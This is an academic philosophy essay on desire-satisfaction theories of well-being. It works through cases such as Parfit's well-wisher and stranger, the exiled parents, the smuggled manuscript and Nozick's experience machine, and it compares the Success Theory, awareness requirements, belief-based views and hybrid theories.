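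The unrestricted theory also has implications for other people's decisions. Suppose two equally ill patients need a drug, there is enough for only one, and a newspaper story has left a hundred thousand readers wanting one in particular to live. If the theory is true, treating that patient benefits all those readers, including those who have forgotten the story and will never hear how it ended. Doctors might still have reasons of fairness to ignore this benefit, but it is strange to think that the readers benefit at all.

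Finally, Lukas has to count desires that people no longer have. He imagines a man who for years wanted, with an intensity of 10, to retire to Florida, and who now wants, with an intensity of 1, to live somewhere else. Moving him to Florida would satisfy the old desire and frustrate the new one, for a net gain of 9. Lukas answers that no real person has only two desires. The man may now also want to be near his family or to avoid alligators, and the move would frustrate those desires too. If someone did have only these two desires, Lukas accepts the result and attributes its oddness to the bizarreness of the case. But a theory of what well-being is has to be right about imagined people too, as Parfit argued about other odd preferences.

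Lukas accepts these implications because the alternatives seem worse. To explain why the deceived businessman is worse off, the theory must count desires regardless of what the person knows or feels, and Lukas argues that attempts to exclude the stranger either fail or lose this advantage. Barrett reports that most philosophers find the implications unacceptable, and desire theorists have usually tried to restrict the theory instead. Parfit proposed counting only desires about one's own life, while others have required the person to be aware that the desire is satisfied.

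## The exiled parent: counting only desires about one's own life

The simplest way to exclude the stranger's recovery is to count only desires about the desirer's own life. Parfit called this view the Success Theory. The well-wisher's desire is about the stranger's life, so satisfying it does the well-wisher no good. But a desire not to be deceived is about one's own life, and deception frustrates it even if nobody finds out. The Success Theory can therefore explain why the deceived businessman is worse off than the man whose family loves him, which Preference-Hedonism can't do because it is a mental state theory.

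Much of what this theory implies depends on what makes a desire "about one's own life". Parfit admitted that it may be unclear which desires this excludes, and he explained the restriction mainly through examples.

### Two parents in exile

In two of the examples, a father lives in exile, cannot communicate with his children and will never learn what becomes of them. One exile simply wants their lives to go well. An avalanche kills one of his children. On the Success Theory, the child's death is not bad for the father, because his desire was about the child's life, just as the well-wisher's was about the stranger's.

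The other exile worked hard to give his children the right education, good habits and psychological strength, but their lives go badly. His choice of education leaves one unemployable, another has a mental breakdown, and another becomes a petty thief. These failures are partly the result of mistakes he made as their parent. One of his strongest desires was to be a successful parent, and he failed, so Parfit concludes that he has had a worse life, although he will never know it.

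This father is harmed by the failure of his own efforts, not by his children's unhappiness as such. If a war had ruined their lives instead, the Success Theory would not count that as bad for him, just as it does not count the avalanche.

Some parents will find the verdict on the avalanche hard to accept, since the exile would be devastated if he heard of his child's death. But he would be grieving for his child, whereas the businessman and the father whose mistakes ruined his children's lives would also have reason to grieve for themselves if they learned the truth. The Success Theory fits that difference fairly well.

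### Can a change of wording get round the rule?

The bereaved exile might say that he wants to live the life of someone whose children's lives go well, which sounds like a desire about his own life. Anyone could likewise want a life in which all their desires are fulfilled, and the Success Theory would then seem to count everything that the unrestricted theory counts.

Parfit replied that such desires are not really about one's own life, and compared them to what philosophers call a Cambridge change. A thing undergoes a Cambridge change whenever any of the true statements about it change. If a man cuts his cheek while shaving, he really changes. It also becomes true of Confucius that he lived on a planet where, later, one more man cut his cheek, but this is only a Cambridge change in Confucius. Similarly, the avalanche makes it true of the exile that his child is dead, but it is not an event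 in his own life.

Lukas tests the Success Theory with another rewording, in which the well-wisher wants to live in a world where the stranger recovers. This desire appears to be about his own life, yet anyone who thought his original desire irrelevant to his well-being must think the same of this one. A Success Theorist can answer that living in such a world is like living on a planet with one more cut cheek. Lukas accepts that a definition of "about one's own life" might exclude the reworded desire, but he knows of no plausible one and leaves the theory's defenders to find it.

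The comparison with Confucius can't serve as that definition. When the unsuccessful parent's son has a breakdown in another country, nothing happens in the father's body or mind. He undergoes only a Cambridge change, in that it becomes true of him that he failed as a parent. The businessman also undergoes only a Cambridge change on the day his wife begins an affair. If Cambridge changes never mattered, the Success Theory would lose the cases that make it attractive. It needs another way to separate facts that belong to a person's life from facts that merely mention the person. Requiring a causal link to what the person did would include the unsuccessful parent but not the businessman, whose misfortune is what other people do. *Concurrent Awareness Desire Satisfactionism* adds that any such line will be vague, and that the theorist will have to explain how borderline desires affect well-being.

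### Harm after death

Preference-Hedonists hold that nothing bad can happen to people once they are dead, since they have no more experiences. Parfit thought that Success Theorists should disagree. Suppose the children's lives fall apart because of their father's mistakes, but only after he has died. Some Success Theorists would ignore this because they disregard the desires of the dead. His argument that they can't do so consistently runs roughly as follows:

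1. If the children's lives had failed while their father was alive in exile, this would have been bad for him, although he would never have known.
2. He wanted to be a successful parent whether the results came before or after his death. If someone had asked him, he would have said so.
3. All that his death does is ensure that he never finds out.
4. Never finding out makes no difference, as the case of the living exile shows.
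5. So the failure is also bad for him if it comes after his death.

Lukas borrows an example from Joel Feinberg that makes the conclusion easier to accept. Judy spends thirty years building an institution. A month before her death it collapses and she is disgraced, but her friends hide this from her and she dies content. If the collapse made her life worse, it is hard to believe that she would have escaped the harm by dying five weeks earlier, before the collapse.

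The third step is the weakest, because death also ends the desire and the person who had it, whereas the living exile still wants his children to do well. Barrett regards this as the core issue about posthumous desires and is inclined to think that satisfying them benefits nobody. One could defend that conclusion by requiring the desire and its object to exist at the same time. Heathwood once proposed such a rule, under which someone who wants fame today gains nothing if he gets it tomorrow but no longer wants it.

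Lukas objects that the rule also excludes desires about the past. A man who won his school's table tennis championship years ago now suspects that it was rigged, and badly wants it to have been fair. The tournament is over, so it doesn't coincide with his desire, but Lukas thinks the man's life is better if the tournament was fair. A defender of the rule might reply that it is true now, while the man has the desire, that the tournament was fair. But then it was also true, on the day the well-wisher met the stranger, that the stranger would recover, so the rule would no longer exclude the well-wisher's desire.

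*Desire Satisfaction and Temporal Well-Being* (2025) asks when a person benefits if the desire and the thing desired occur at different times. If Judy's institution collapses after her death, she isn't alive to be harmed when it happens. Parfit gives the harm no date, writing only that the later failure "makes it true that I had a worse life". The collapse determines whether the work Judy did in her last years succeeded, without causing any change in those years.

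### Overvold's rule

Overvold wanted to avoid posthumous benefit and harm altogether, so in 1980 he proposed excluding any desire for something that could be the case when the person doesn't exist. This rule excludes the desire that the stranger recover, since the stranger could recover after the well-wisher's death. Overvold was mainly concerned with the problem of self-sacrifice. His example is a father who gives his life so that his children may prosper. Since the children can prosper after his death, the rule excludes this desire, and the father's act no longer looks like self-interest.

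Von Kriegstein (2018), in *Scales for Scope*, argues that the rule is both too strict and too loose. An author may want people to appreciate her books. People could appreciate them after her death, so the rule excludes the desire even if the praise comes while she is alive. Overvold could reply that she has two desires, one about her lifetime and one about afterwards, and that only the first counts. But the rule also counts a desire to live in a universe with an even number of stars, because nobody can live in a universe without existing. Lukas's reworded desire about the stranger counts for the same reason.

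The rule doesn't fully solve the problem of self-sacrifice, either. Barrett cites an objection from the philosopher David Velleman about someone who wants above all to do their duty and does it even though it harms them terribly. A person has to exist to do their duty, so the rule counts this desire, and the sacrifice again looks like self-interest.

### The fan whose team wins

Heathwood thinks that both the Success Theory and Overvold's rule exclude too many desires. Many people want their team to win as strongly as they want anything for themselves, and supporting it is an important part of who they are. When the team wins, this seems good for them, even though the desire was about the team. Any hedonist would count the pleasure a fan takes in the victory, so Heathwood sees no reason for a desire theorist not to count the satisfied desire.

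A Success Theorist can reasonably reply that a fan who sees the match enjoys the win and wants that enjoyment. A desire about one's own experience is a desire about one's own life, so the theory already counts the fan's pleasure. To test whether the victory itself does the fan any good, we need a fan who never learns the result, perhaps because he dies on a polar expedition during the match. His case is much closer to the well-wisher's. Some readers may still hesitate to treat the two cases alike, because the fan had followed the team all his life, whereas the well-wisher spoke to the stranger once. If that difference matters, a desire's place in someone's life may be more important than what the desire is about.

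A case from Dale Dorsey, which von Kriegstein quotes, supports the same conclusion. Two people want to spend their lives travelling to poor villages to vaccinate children. For one, the success of her life depends on it, while the other sees it as a sacrifice she makes for moral reasons. They appear to want exactly the same thing, so a rule about the subject matter of desires can't treat them differently.

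### Aims and central ends

Griffin compared his wish that a stranger on a train should succeed with his wish that his own children should prosper. Only his children's prosperity was one of his "central ends", on which the success of his life would depend. This suggests counting only desires for central ends. The stranger's recovery is not a central end of the well-wisher, so it does him no good. Unlike the Success Theory, this rule implies that the avalanche is bad for the bereaved exile if his children's prosperity was one of his central ends, even though he did nothing wrong.

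Lukas asks what makes an end central. The strength of the desire isn't enough, because he wants the earth to stay in its orbit as intensely as he wants to keep his job, but he acts only to keep his job. A better suggestion is that central ends are those people both want intensely and act to bring about.

He then changes the stranger's case to meet this condition. The well-wisher makes the cure one of his central ends, offers the stranger some encouraging words, and dies soon afterwards while enrolling in medical school. Years later the stranger, who has become suicidally depressed, remembers the words, starts taking his medicine and recovers. Lukas thinks that anyone who denied that the cure benefited the original well-wisher has no reason to think it benefits this one, who also never learns of it. But this case differs in a relevant way, because the man tried to bring about the cure and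 his efforts worked. Anyone who agrees that the unsuccessful parent's life went worse because his efforts failed can say that this man's life went better because his succeeded.

The philosopher Thomas Scanlon described an astronomer who has spent his life on a theory that the chemical composition of a distant star will confirm or refute. The astronomer's well-being may depend on what the star is made of, though most people's doesn't, even if they have a wish about it. As Lukas reads Scanlon, this is because the object of the astronomer's desire is one of his rational aims. The well-wisher has no such aim concerning the stranger, so his desire doesn't count.

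The astronomer can't affect the star, but he can achieve a correct theory of it, and the star's composition determines whether he has, much as the children's later lives determine whether the exile was a successful parent. Dorsey's reluctant vaccinator is a harder case for Scanlon's rule. Protecting children from disease is surely a rational aim, and she devotes her life to it, so the rule seems to count her success as good for her even though she considers that life a sacrifice. Scanlon could answer that she gains in one way and loses more in others.

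### A scale instead of a line

Von Kriegstein gives up the search for a line between desires that count and desires that don't. Any desire theory must explain why some satisfied desires benefit people more than others, and he suggests that the irrelevant ones are simply those that score zero. He illustrates this with five versions of the stranger's recovery:

| What the well-wisher does and learns | How much the recovery adds to his well-being |
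|---|---|
| He never thinks of the stranger again | Nothing |
| He reads about the recovery and is mildly pleased | Something |
| He secretly gives money towards the medical bills but never learns the outcome | Something |
| He starts a research foundation and gives it most of his time but never learns the outcome | More |
| He starts the foundation, learns of the recovery and is elated | A great deal |

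The theory has two measures. While people don't believe they have what they want, the measure is their commitment, meaning what they do or resolve to do to bring it about. Once they believe they have it, the measure is how pleasant they find it. In both cases, what they want must really happen. Von Kriegstein chose these measures because he thinks they show how central a desire or pleasure is to a person's identity. His theory also allows for self-sacrifice. The father who dies for his children benefits if they prosper, but he will usually be worse off overall because he gives up every other project and pleasure he might have had.

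Von Kriegstein considers a friend with an incurable disease. You can do nothing to help, so you are less committed to your friend's recovery than to buying new jeans next week, although the recovery matters more to you. He answers that your distress at the illness counts heavily against your well-being, and that you would be overjoyed if your friend recovered. This explains why the recovery would be so good for you if you heard about it. But if you lose touch and your friend recovers without your knowledge, the theory implies that you gain nothing.

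The case of the physicist in *Concurrent Awareness Desire Satisfactionism* raises a more serious difficulty. He is so determined to make the number of atoms in the universe prime that he performs experiments to bring it about. Von Kriegstein's theory implies that he benefits greatly if the number happens to be prime, because it doesn't require a person's efforts to have caused the result. Von Kriegstein could add that requirement. The physicist would then not benefit from a coincidence, while the man who founded the research institute would still benefit from the cure it discovered.

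### Being attracted to something

Heathwood (2019), in *Which Desires Are Relevant to Well-Being?*, distinguishes two senses of "desire". In the behavioural sense, people want whatever they are disposed to try to get. In the other sense, they want what genuinely appeals to them. He takes an example from Justin Gosling, who longs for a country walk after a morning's work but goes to comfort a depressed acquaintance instead. Gosling freely chose the visit, so he wanted it more in the behavioural sense, but only the walk appealed to him.

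Heathwood proposes that only desires of genuine attraction count towards well-being. If you badly want the last slice of pizza but let a friend have it because that seems decent, you have made a small sacrifice, even though you chose to. If the thought of your friend enjoying the slice appeals to you more, you may be better off giving it away. The rule can also distinguish Dorsey's two vaccinators, as long as the work attracts one of them and the other does it only out of duty.

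Heathwood's distinction doesn't exclude the desire for the stranger's recovery, because a sympathetic person may be genuinely attracted to the thought of it. He answers that case instead with the belief-based desire theory, on which the well-wisher gains nothing because he never believes that the stranger has recovered.

A being that has goals but finds nothing appealing might be a counterexample to the rule. If it aims to win a game of chess and does, it seems to have gained something. Heathwood suspects that readers who think so are picturing Spock from *Star Trek*, who does have feelings. A being that didn't mind losing would get no more out of winning than the chess computer Deep Blue did. This seems right about chess, but a human case is less clear. A severely depressed doctor might treat her patients well for years even though nothing appeals to her any more. The rule implies that her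 success does her no good in itself, but some people will think it does.

### For whose sake?

Barrett argues that all these rules overlook the person for whose sake one wants something. Philosophers usually describe a desire by who has it, what they want and how strongly they want it. Barrett adds the person for whose sake they want it as a fourth element and writes the relation as D(A, x, s, t): agent A desires x with strength s for the sake of t. A father may want his daughter to win a prize for her sake or for his own, and she might well resent his wanting it for his own. On Barrett's theory, something is good for people to the extent that they want it for their own sake. The well-wisher wants the cure for the stranger's sake, so the cure does the well-wisher no good.

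A well-wisher might want the stranger to recover for the stranger's own sake. Barrett replies that if the well-wisher felt he had met a kindred spirit, it becomes plausible that the recovery benefits him, as his child's or partner's recovery would. Without some such story, the desire is bizarre, and the case belongs with that of the man who counts blades of grass.

Barrett denies that wanting something for a person's sake just means wanting what is good for that person, which would make the proposal circular. A parent can admit that a dissolute adult child is very well off and still want the child to become virtuous, for the child's sake, even if that made the child somewhat worse off. Barrett takes the fourth element to be a basic psychological fact that needs no further analysis.

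Von Kriegstein had already objected to Wayne Sumner's similar proposal that desires don't count if people hold them on disinterested grounds. Parents can benefit when their children prosper, von Kriegstein argued, even if they want it entirely for the children's sake. Barrett would reply that people in close relationships come to want such things for themselves too. That is probably true of most parents, but an exile could have raised his children well and wanted them to prosper only for their sake. On Barrett's theory, he would then gain nothing when they prospered, whereas a more self-centred father who had done exactly the same for his children would benefit when his did.

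## The author who never hears of his success: requiring awareness

In *Concurrent Awareness Desire Satisfactionism*, the philosopher Paul Forrester describes an author living under a repressive government who works for years on a manuscript and wants above all for other people in his field to read it. He gives it to a friend, who smuggles it out of the country and finds a publisher. The book does very well, but the author never finds out. Forrester thinks the author is no better off for the book's success. Yet the Success Theory implies that he is better off, because his desire is clearly about his own life and work.

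If Forrester is right, Parfit's restriction picks out the wrong feature of the stranger's case. The well-wisher's desire is about someone else and the author's is about himself, but neither man ever learns that his desire was satisfied. Forrester therefore proposes an awareness requirement, on which a satisfied desire benefits people only if they are aware that it is satisfied. This implies that neither man benefits, without requiring us to decide which desires are about a person's own life. It also allows that the well-wisher would be better off if he heard of the recovery, though hedonists would attribute this to his relief.

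Forrester concedes that intuition alone can't settle what to say about the author, but he thinks that anyone who denies that the cure benefits the well-wisher should also deny that the book's success benefits the author. This is doubtful. Imagine a second author, just as hopeful and hard-working, whose friend meets a border patrol that burns the manuscript. He never hears what happened either. It is natural to think that his life went worse than the first author's, because his years of work came to nothing. But if one well-wisher's stranger is cured and another's is not, neither well-wisher's life seems to have gone worse than the other's. Readers who share both reactions have a reason to keep the Success Theory.

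### Believing that you have what you want

The awareness requirement is related to an older idea that Griffin named the experience requirement. Hawkins notes that some philosophers use this name for the weaker claim that a good life must contain good experiences, but she recommends using it for the stricter claim that nothing can benefit or harm people unless it enters their experience. Even the stricter claim doesn't imply a mental state theory, because what is good for people could still be a fact about the world, such as a friend's loyalty, that is good for them only if they know about it.

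Heathwood (2005), in *Desire-Satisfaction Theories of Welfare*, expects many desire theorists to regard any such requirement as "treasonous", and then goes further by dropping the condition that the desire must actually be satisfied. On his belief-based desire theory, people benefit whenever they want something and believe at the same time that they have it, and the benefit equals the intensity of the desire. If they want it and believe they don't have it, they lose the same amount. If they have no opinion, their well-being doesn't change. Suppose the author's desire for success has an intensity of 9. He gains 9 units if he believes the book has succeeded and loses 9 if he believes it has failed, whatever has actually happened to the book.

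The theory deals neatly with changes of mind. Because of such cases, Lukas had to say that moving a man to Florida could benefit him when he no longer wanted to go. Heathwood imagines Ellie, who as a teenager wants rock and roll at her fiftieth birthday party. She keeps wanting it for decades, but shortly before the party she comes to prefer easy listening. His theory implies that easy listening will make the party better for her, because that is what she will want while she hears it. It also implies that the years she spent looking forward to rock and roll were good for her.

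Heathwood's theory can even explain some losses that people never notice. Griffin thought that someone cheated out of an inheritance they never expected is worse off without knowing it. On Heathwood's theory, the theft can be bad for the victim overall, though not in itself, because the money would have paid for many things the victim would have wanted and believed they had.

But the stranger's case doesn't require anyone to drop the requirement of actual satisfaction. Heathwood accepts that a theory requiring both awareness and actual satisfaction would already imply that the well-wisher gains nothing. He drops the second requirement on the grounds that "what you don't know can't hurt you", and that a person whose beliefs change for the better has all that a benefit requires. This commits him to saying that the experience machine is good for its user. He accepts this in *Desire Satisfactionism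 and Hedonism*, where he says that a deceived life can rank high in well-being and low in dignity, virtue or achievement. The deceived businessman is harder to explain in this way, because he may be as virtuous and accomplished as the man whose family loves him.

Forrester adds that if belief is enough, people can make themselves better off by deceiving themselves. A pill that convinced the author of his success would do him as much good as a letter from his publisher, and more good than actual success without the letter. Heathwood could reply that false beliefs tend to collapse and that the best way to make people believe they have succeeded is usually for them to succeed. That is good practical advice, but the theory still implies that the pill would be just as good if its effects lasted.

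### True belief, knowledge and awareness

One could instead require the belief to be true. The machine then loses most of its appeal, because a user who wants to write a novel falsely believes he is writing one. It keeps some value because he also wants pleasant experiences and really has them.

Forrester thinks true belief is still not enough. Most people have some satisfied desires that they don't know about, and if true belief were enough, they could benefit from these by convincing themselves that everything was as they wished. Suppose the author believes his book is a triumph because he had a vivid dream about it. He is right, but only by luck. Forrester calls the result "ersatz well-being" and holds that the belief must be connected to the facts in whatever way turns true belief into knowledge.

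The dream example is persuasive because the author is being foolish, but other lucky beliefs are harder to dismiss. Suppose the police confiscate the publisher's letter, and a friend who knows nothing about it forges a similar one to cheer the author up. The author celebrates a success that has really happened. It is hard to believe that the forgery stops this success from doing him any good.

A knowledge requirement also makes people's well-being depend on what could easily have happened. Forrester says beliefs that fall short of knowledge are "unsafe" and so too unreliable to secure someone's well-being. Suppose a woman loves her husband, but last year she came close to falling in love with someone else, and if she had, she would have hidden it well. Her husband's belief that she loved him could easily have been false, so by this standard he may not have known it. It would be strange to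 conclude that her love did him no good that year.

Forrester's own requirement is even stronger. By awareness he means conscious knowledge, and people must also be aware that they have the desire. Philosophical zombies, imagined beings that behave like us but have no consciousness, might know things and even have desires, and so might advanced computers. Forrester thinks nothing can be good or bad for them, and requiring only knowledge wouldn't give that result.

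Requiring consciousness raises the question of how often people have to think about what they have. Heathwood counts only desires and beliefs that a person is conscious of at the time. Otherwise, he says, our lives would be getting better at every moment because we want not to be killed by a meteor in the next three seconds and believe that we won't be. But a happily married surgeon doesn't think about her marriage during an operation, so on this view it does her no good in those hours. The awareness requirement seems to have the same consequence if the awareness has to be conscious at the time. If it doesn't, our lives would again be getting better at every moment because we aren't being killed by a meteor.

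### Everything you want, and no idea that you have it

Forrester uses two cases to show that well-being requires both satisfied desires and awareness that they are satisfied. In the first, all of a person's desires are satisfied, but the person believes that none are and is miserable every day. In the second, all of a person's desires are frustrated, but the person believes that every one is satisfied, much like someone in the experience machine. The unrestricted desire theory implies that the miserable person is perfectly well off, and the belief-based theory implies the same about the deluded person. Forrester thinks that neither is well off, and his awareness requirement explains both verdicts.

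A defender of the unrestricted theory can reply that nobody could live the miserable life Forrester describes, because miserable people strongly want to stop feeling that way, and that desire is frustrated. Forrester could limit the example to desires about things other than one's own feelings. On the unrestricted theory, the misery would then count against the life and the satisfied desires would count in its favor. If the person cared much more about the world than about feeling better, the theory would still imply that this wretched life was a very good one, so the example keeps some of its force.

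Forrester infers that people can be badly off while believing that they are well off, but can't be well off while believing that they are badly off. In *Knowing well-being*, Wiland defends the stronger claim that you are doing well if and only if you know that you are, though he admits some doubts. Babies are an obvious problem for this claim, because a baby can thrive without having any view about how its life is going.

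Two of Forrester's other arguments are weaker. In one, the twins Ann and Beth both want their town to refurbish its park, and only Ann knows it is happening. Forrester says only an awareness requirement could explain why Ann is better off. But Ann presumably enjoys the news, and both hedonists and ordinary desire theorists can count that enjoyment as a benefit. In the other, somebody offers you a dollar to forget that all your desires are satisfied. Forrester says anyone who rejects the requirement should gladly accept. But they could sensibly refuse, because forgetting would leave them anxious and they want to know that their desires are satisfied.

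### Do we also want to know?

Yu defends the unrestricted theory by arguing that the well-wisher's frustrated wish to know hides the benefit of the cure. In one of his examples, people who want their mother to be happy usually also want to know whether she is, and someone with no interest in knowing would hardly seem to care about her.

One objection is that the frustration seems to begin too early to hide the benefit of the cure, since the well-wisher is ignorant from the day he meets the stranger. Yu answers that people want to know such things only once there is something to know, so the wish is not frustrated until the stranger's fate is settled, at about the time of the cure. He adds that even if the frustration did begin earlier, we may mistake a smaller gain for no gain. If wanting the cure has an intensity of 5 and wanting to know has an intensity of 3, a well-wisher who hears about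 the cure gains 8 units, while one who never hears gains 5.

Forrester tests the proposal with two exact duplicates of Parfit in different worlds. Both want the number of atoms in their world to be prime, and both want to know whether it is. Neither ever finds out, but the number is prime in one world and not in the other. What Yu's theory implies depends on the strengths of the two desires:

| Wants the number to be prime | Wants to know | Well-being if it is prime | Well-being if it isn't |
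|---|---|---|---|
| Strength 1 | Strength 10 | 1 − 10 = −9 | −1 − 10 = −11 |
| Strength 10 | Strength 1 | 10 − 1 = 9 | −10 − 1 = −11 |

We might well overlook the difference between −9 and −11, but not the one between 9 and −11. So Yu's explanation works only when people care much more about knowing than about the thing itself, and Forrester thinks they rarely if ever do.

Forrester also asks whether every desire must come with a desire to know that it is satisfied. If so, the desire to know comes with a further desire to know whether that one is satisfied, and so on without end. Their combined strength can still be finite. If the original desire has a strength of 10 and each further desire is half as strong as the one before, the further desires (5 + 2.5 + 1.25 and so on) add up to 10. But then, whenever someone wants anything, half the total strength of these desires concerns their own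 knowledge, which is hard to believe. If each further desire is only a tenth as strong as the one before, they add up to about 1.1, which is too little to hide the benefit of satisfying the original desire.

Yu avoids the regress because he says only that people usually want to know. Forrester replies that some creatures may never want to know. For example, a dog wants its owner to be home, and the owner is hiding in the bathroom. The dog has no concept of knowledge, so it can't want to know whether its owner is in, yet it seems no better off until it finds out. This is a good objection to Yu, though hedonists can explain the case just as well. The case also creates a difficulty for Forrester, who says that a creature must be aware of its desires to benefit from them. If the dog lacks the concept of knowledge, it presumably lacks the concept of desire too. Forrester answers that wanting something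 requires having a concept of it, but being aware of something doesn't.

### Betrayals nobody discovers

The awareness requirement can explain why the deceived businessman is worse off than the man whose family loves him. The loved man has what he wants and knows it, while the deceived man only thinks he has it. But the requirement may make the deception look less bad than it is. Suppose each man's desire for his wife's love has an intensity of 8. On an ordinary desire theory, the loved man gains 8 units and the deceived man loses 8. If awareness is necessary for harms as well as benefits, the deceived man gets 0 until he finds out, the same as a man who never cared whether his wife loved him.

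Yu describes two businessmen who both want love and respect but have no belief about whether they are loved and respected. One is, and the other isn't. Yu thinks the loved man has the better life, but any theory that makes belief necessary for both benefit and harm implies that neither is better off. Similarly, Parfit's unsuccessful parent never learns how his children turned out, so on such a theory he would have been no better off if he had brought them up well.

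Requiring awareness also has an awkward implication in the case of the smuggled manuscript. The author's friend took a great risk for his sake and got his life's work into print. If awareness is necessary, this did the author no good, and would have benefited him only once somebody told him. If he had heard the news twenty years later, he would probably have said that his years of work had been worthwhile all along. Forrester holds that the desire, its object and the awareness must all be present at the same time, so he would have to say that the benefit began on the day the author heard the news.

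This rule about timing also excludes benefit and harm after death, which Forrester regards as an advantage. Heathwood reaches the same result and points out that we may still have a duty to bury people as they wished, although doing so does them no good. Believing that we would do so was good for them while they were alive. Many readers will welcome this result but may be less happy with what the rule implies for Judy, who never learned that her institution had collapsed a month before her death. On Forrester's theory, the collapse deprived her only of the benefit she would have had in that last month.

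Defenders of the Success Theory reject the requirement because of cases like these. Parfit held that if an exile fails as a parent, it is irrelevant that he never knows. The exile wanted to be a good parent, not to find out whether he had been one. What someone aims at can differ from what is good for them, as the stranger's case shows. But the exile failed at something he did with his own life, which makes it easier to believe that the failure is bad for him.

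A compromise would require awareness for benefits but not for harms. Sumner's theory works roughly this way. He holds that well-being is happiness that doesn't depend on false information or on values that are not one's own, and Hawkins points out that on this view people can be worse off than they think but never better off. If a desire theorist adopted the same compromise, undiscovered betrayals and failures would be bad for people. But the stranger's death would also be bad for a well-wisher who never heard of it, which is as hard to believe as the claim that the stranger's cure benefits the well-wisher. To avoid this, the theorist would have to count only frustrated desires about one's own life as harms, which brings back the rule that the awareness requirement was supposed to replace.

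### What the machine and the stranger rule out together

Nozick's machine counts against theories on which nothing outside a person's mind affects their well-being. Parfit's stranger counts against theories on which any event a person wants benefits them, even if it has no place in their life. The table adds the cases of the author and the exile who fails as a parent. It assumes that the machine's user wants a real life and not only the experience of one.

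| Theory | Is life in the machine as good as a real life that feels the same? | Does the cure benefit the well-wisher? | Does the book's success benefit the author? | Is the exile worse off for having failed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonism | Yes | No | No | No |
| Belief-based desire theory | Yes | No | No | No |
| Unrestricted desire theory | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Success Theory | No | No | Yes | Yes |
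| Desire theory requiring awareness for benefits and harms | No | No | No | No |
| Objective list theory | No | No | Yes, if achievement is on the list | Yes, if being a good parent is on the list |
| Hybrid theory: wanting what is worth having | No | No | Yes, if achievement is worth having | Yes, if being a good parent is worth having |
| Hybrid theory: enjoying what is worth having | No | No | No | No |

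Most people answer "no" to the questions about the machine and the stranger. Hedonism and the belief-based theory wrongly imply "yes" about the machine, and the unrestricted theory wrongly implies "yes" about the stranger. The other five theories imply "no" in both cases. So Nozick's and Parfit's cases together count against three theories, but we can't use them to choose among the other five. The cases of the author and the exile can help anyone who is confident in their judgments about them to choose, because the five theories disagree about whether a person's life can go well or badly in ways that they never discover.

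### Wanting things that are worth having

Parfit ended his appendix with the proposal that became the model for hybrid theories. He suggested that hedonists and objective list theorists were both half right, and that each side had "put forward as sufficient something that was only necessary". On this view, well-being consists in having knowledge, rational activity, mutual love and the awareness of beauty while strongly wanting them.

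This proposal explains why life in the machine is not the best life, since it offers neither mutual love nor much knowledge. The stranger's cure is no problem for the proposal either, because the cure, though worth wanting, isn't something the well-wisher has or does. Parfit moves between saying that people must want these goods and saying that they must take pleasure in them. As the table shows, the difference matters for the author, who wants success and achieves it but never enjoys it.

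Forrester's theory has a similar structure. He holds that a benefit is a whole made up of a desire, the fact that satisfies it and the person's awareness of both, and that none of these is worth anything on its own. But unlike Parfit's proposal, his argument doesn't need a list of worthwhile things. The main difficulty for Parfit's proposal is explaining what belongs on that list, and why, without appealing to what people want or enjoy.

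Heathwood suggests that one way to make the idea precise is to score everything people might want by how worthy of desire it is. Suppose we multiply this score by the strength of the desire. Rawls's man wants to count blades of grass with a strength of 10, but the counting scores only 0.1, so it adds 1 unit to his life. He could instead do mathematics, which scores 1 and which he would want with a strength of 5. The theory implies that he would be five times better off doing something he cares about half as much. Some readers will agree, but others will find this paternalistic. Heathwood suspects that many desire theorists who count only the desires people would have if they were better informed are really hybrid theorists who avoid saying that people can want the wrong things.

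Parfit's own version is stricter, because he says that pleasure in many other kinds of object has no value. A warm bath involves little or no knowledge, love or beauty, yet it seems to do a tired person some good. A hybrid theorist could add pleasure itself to the list of worthwhile things, but then the grass-counter's contentment would count as well, whatever it was about. Pain is even harder for a hybrid theory to account for. A toothache is bad for the person who has it simply because of how it feels, and a list of worthy and unworthy objects doesn't help explain why.

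## The desire machine: changing desires to fit the world

Desire theories escape Nozick's objection because most people want real friends, work and lives, which the experience machine doesn't provide. But someone without those desires could get everything they wanted inside it. In *The Experience Machine Objection to Desire Satisfactionism*, Lowe and Stenberg (2017) argue that if the machine is a serious problem for hedonism, it is also one for desire theories. They raise two objections, one much like Nozick's and one about whether a desire theorist should try to acquire the desire to plug in.

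### Someone who wants to plug in

Imagine a man who cares only about how his life feels. He wants the experience of writing a novel but has no wish to write one, and he understands exactly what the machine does. Desire theories imply that he would do very well inside it. Counting only well-informed desires makes no difference, because he isn't missing any information.

Bramble thinks this man would still be missing out on something. He writes that when people say they would happily plug in, we tend to feel that they are making a mistake, and not just about their own preferences. He suggests treating the machine as an objection to both hedonism and desire theories. Nozick had already refused to say that the machine is bad because people don't want it.

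Desire theorists are in a better position here than hedonists. Hedonism implies that the machine is best even for people who hate the idea, whereas desire theories imply this only for people who want it, which many readers will accept. The implications of desire theories may be harder to accept in a case without a machine. Suppose the deceived businessman had only wanted to feel loved and never cared whether he was. Desire theories then imply that his family's contempt did not make him worse off.

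Lowe and Stenberg's second objection concerns everyone else. Suppose a woman wants real friends with a strength of 8 and real achievements with a strength of 7. She has the friends but not the achievements, so on the summing theory these desires give her a total of 8 − 7 = 1. In the machine she would have neither, for a total of −15. Acquiring a desire of strength 10 to be in the machine would only raise that total to −5. But if she also stopped wanting real friends and achievements, her total in the machine would be 10. The summing theory therefore implies that she is better off outside the machine with her current desires, but would be better off still if she changed them and went in.

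### A machine that leaves the world alone

People who can change their desires to fit the world no longer need the experience machine's illusion. In *The desire machine*, Forrester (2024) imagines a device that performs minor neurosurgery to make its users want everything that actually happens. They then return to the real world, unchanged, and are pleased with all of it. Because they approve of whatever happens, they lose any motive to change things and become lethargic.

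Leaving aside anyone the user might neglect, Forrester thinks using the machine clearly would not be good for the user. But desire theories imply that it would be, because the user's desires are satisfied, and so does hedonism, because the user enjoys life. Truth-adjusted hedonism doesn't avoid the problem, since the user takes pleasure in things that are really happening. Nor does the Success Theory, because the user wants every event, including those in their own life. The awareness requirement, which Forrester defended in *Concurrent Awareness Desire Satisfactionism*, doesn't help either, because users can see what is happening around them and know that they want it.

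A desire theorist might reply that people who want whatever happens wouldn't bother to eat, so they wouldn't live long enough to have many satisfied desires. But Nozick's friendly beings from another galaxy could feed them. A better reply is that we are reacting to the sort of person the user has become, not to how well the user's life goes. Forrester himself says that life after the desire machine is arguably worse than life in the experience machine because the user has become a pitiable kind of person. A desire theorist could accept that the user is pitiable but well off, as some hedonists do about users of Nozick's machine.

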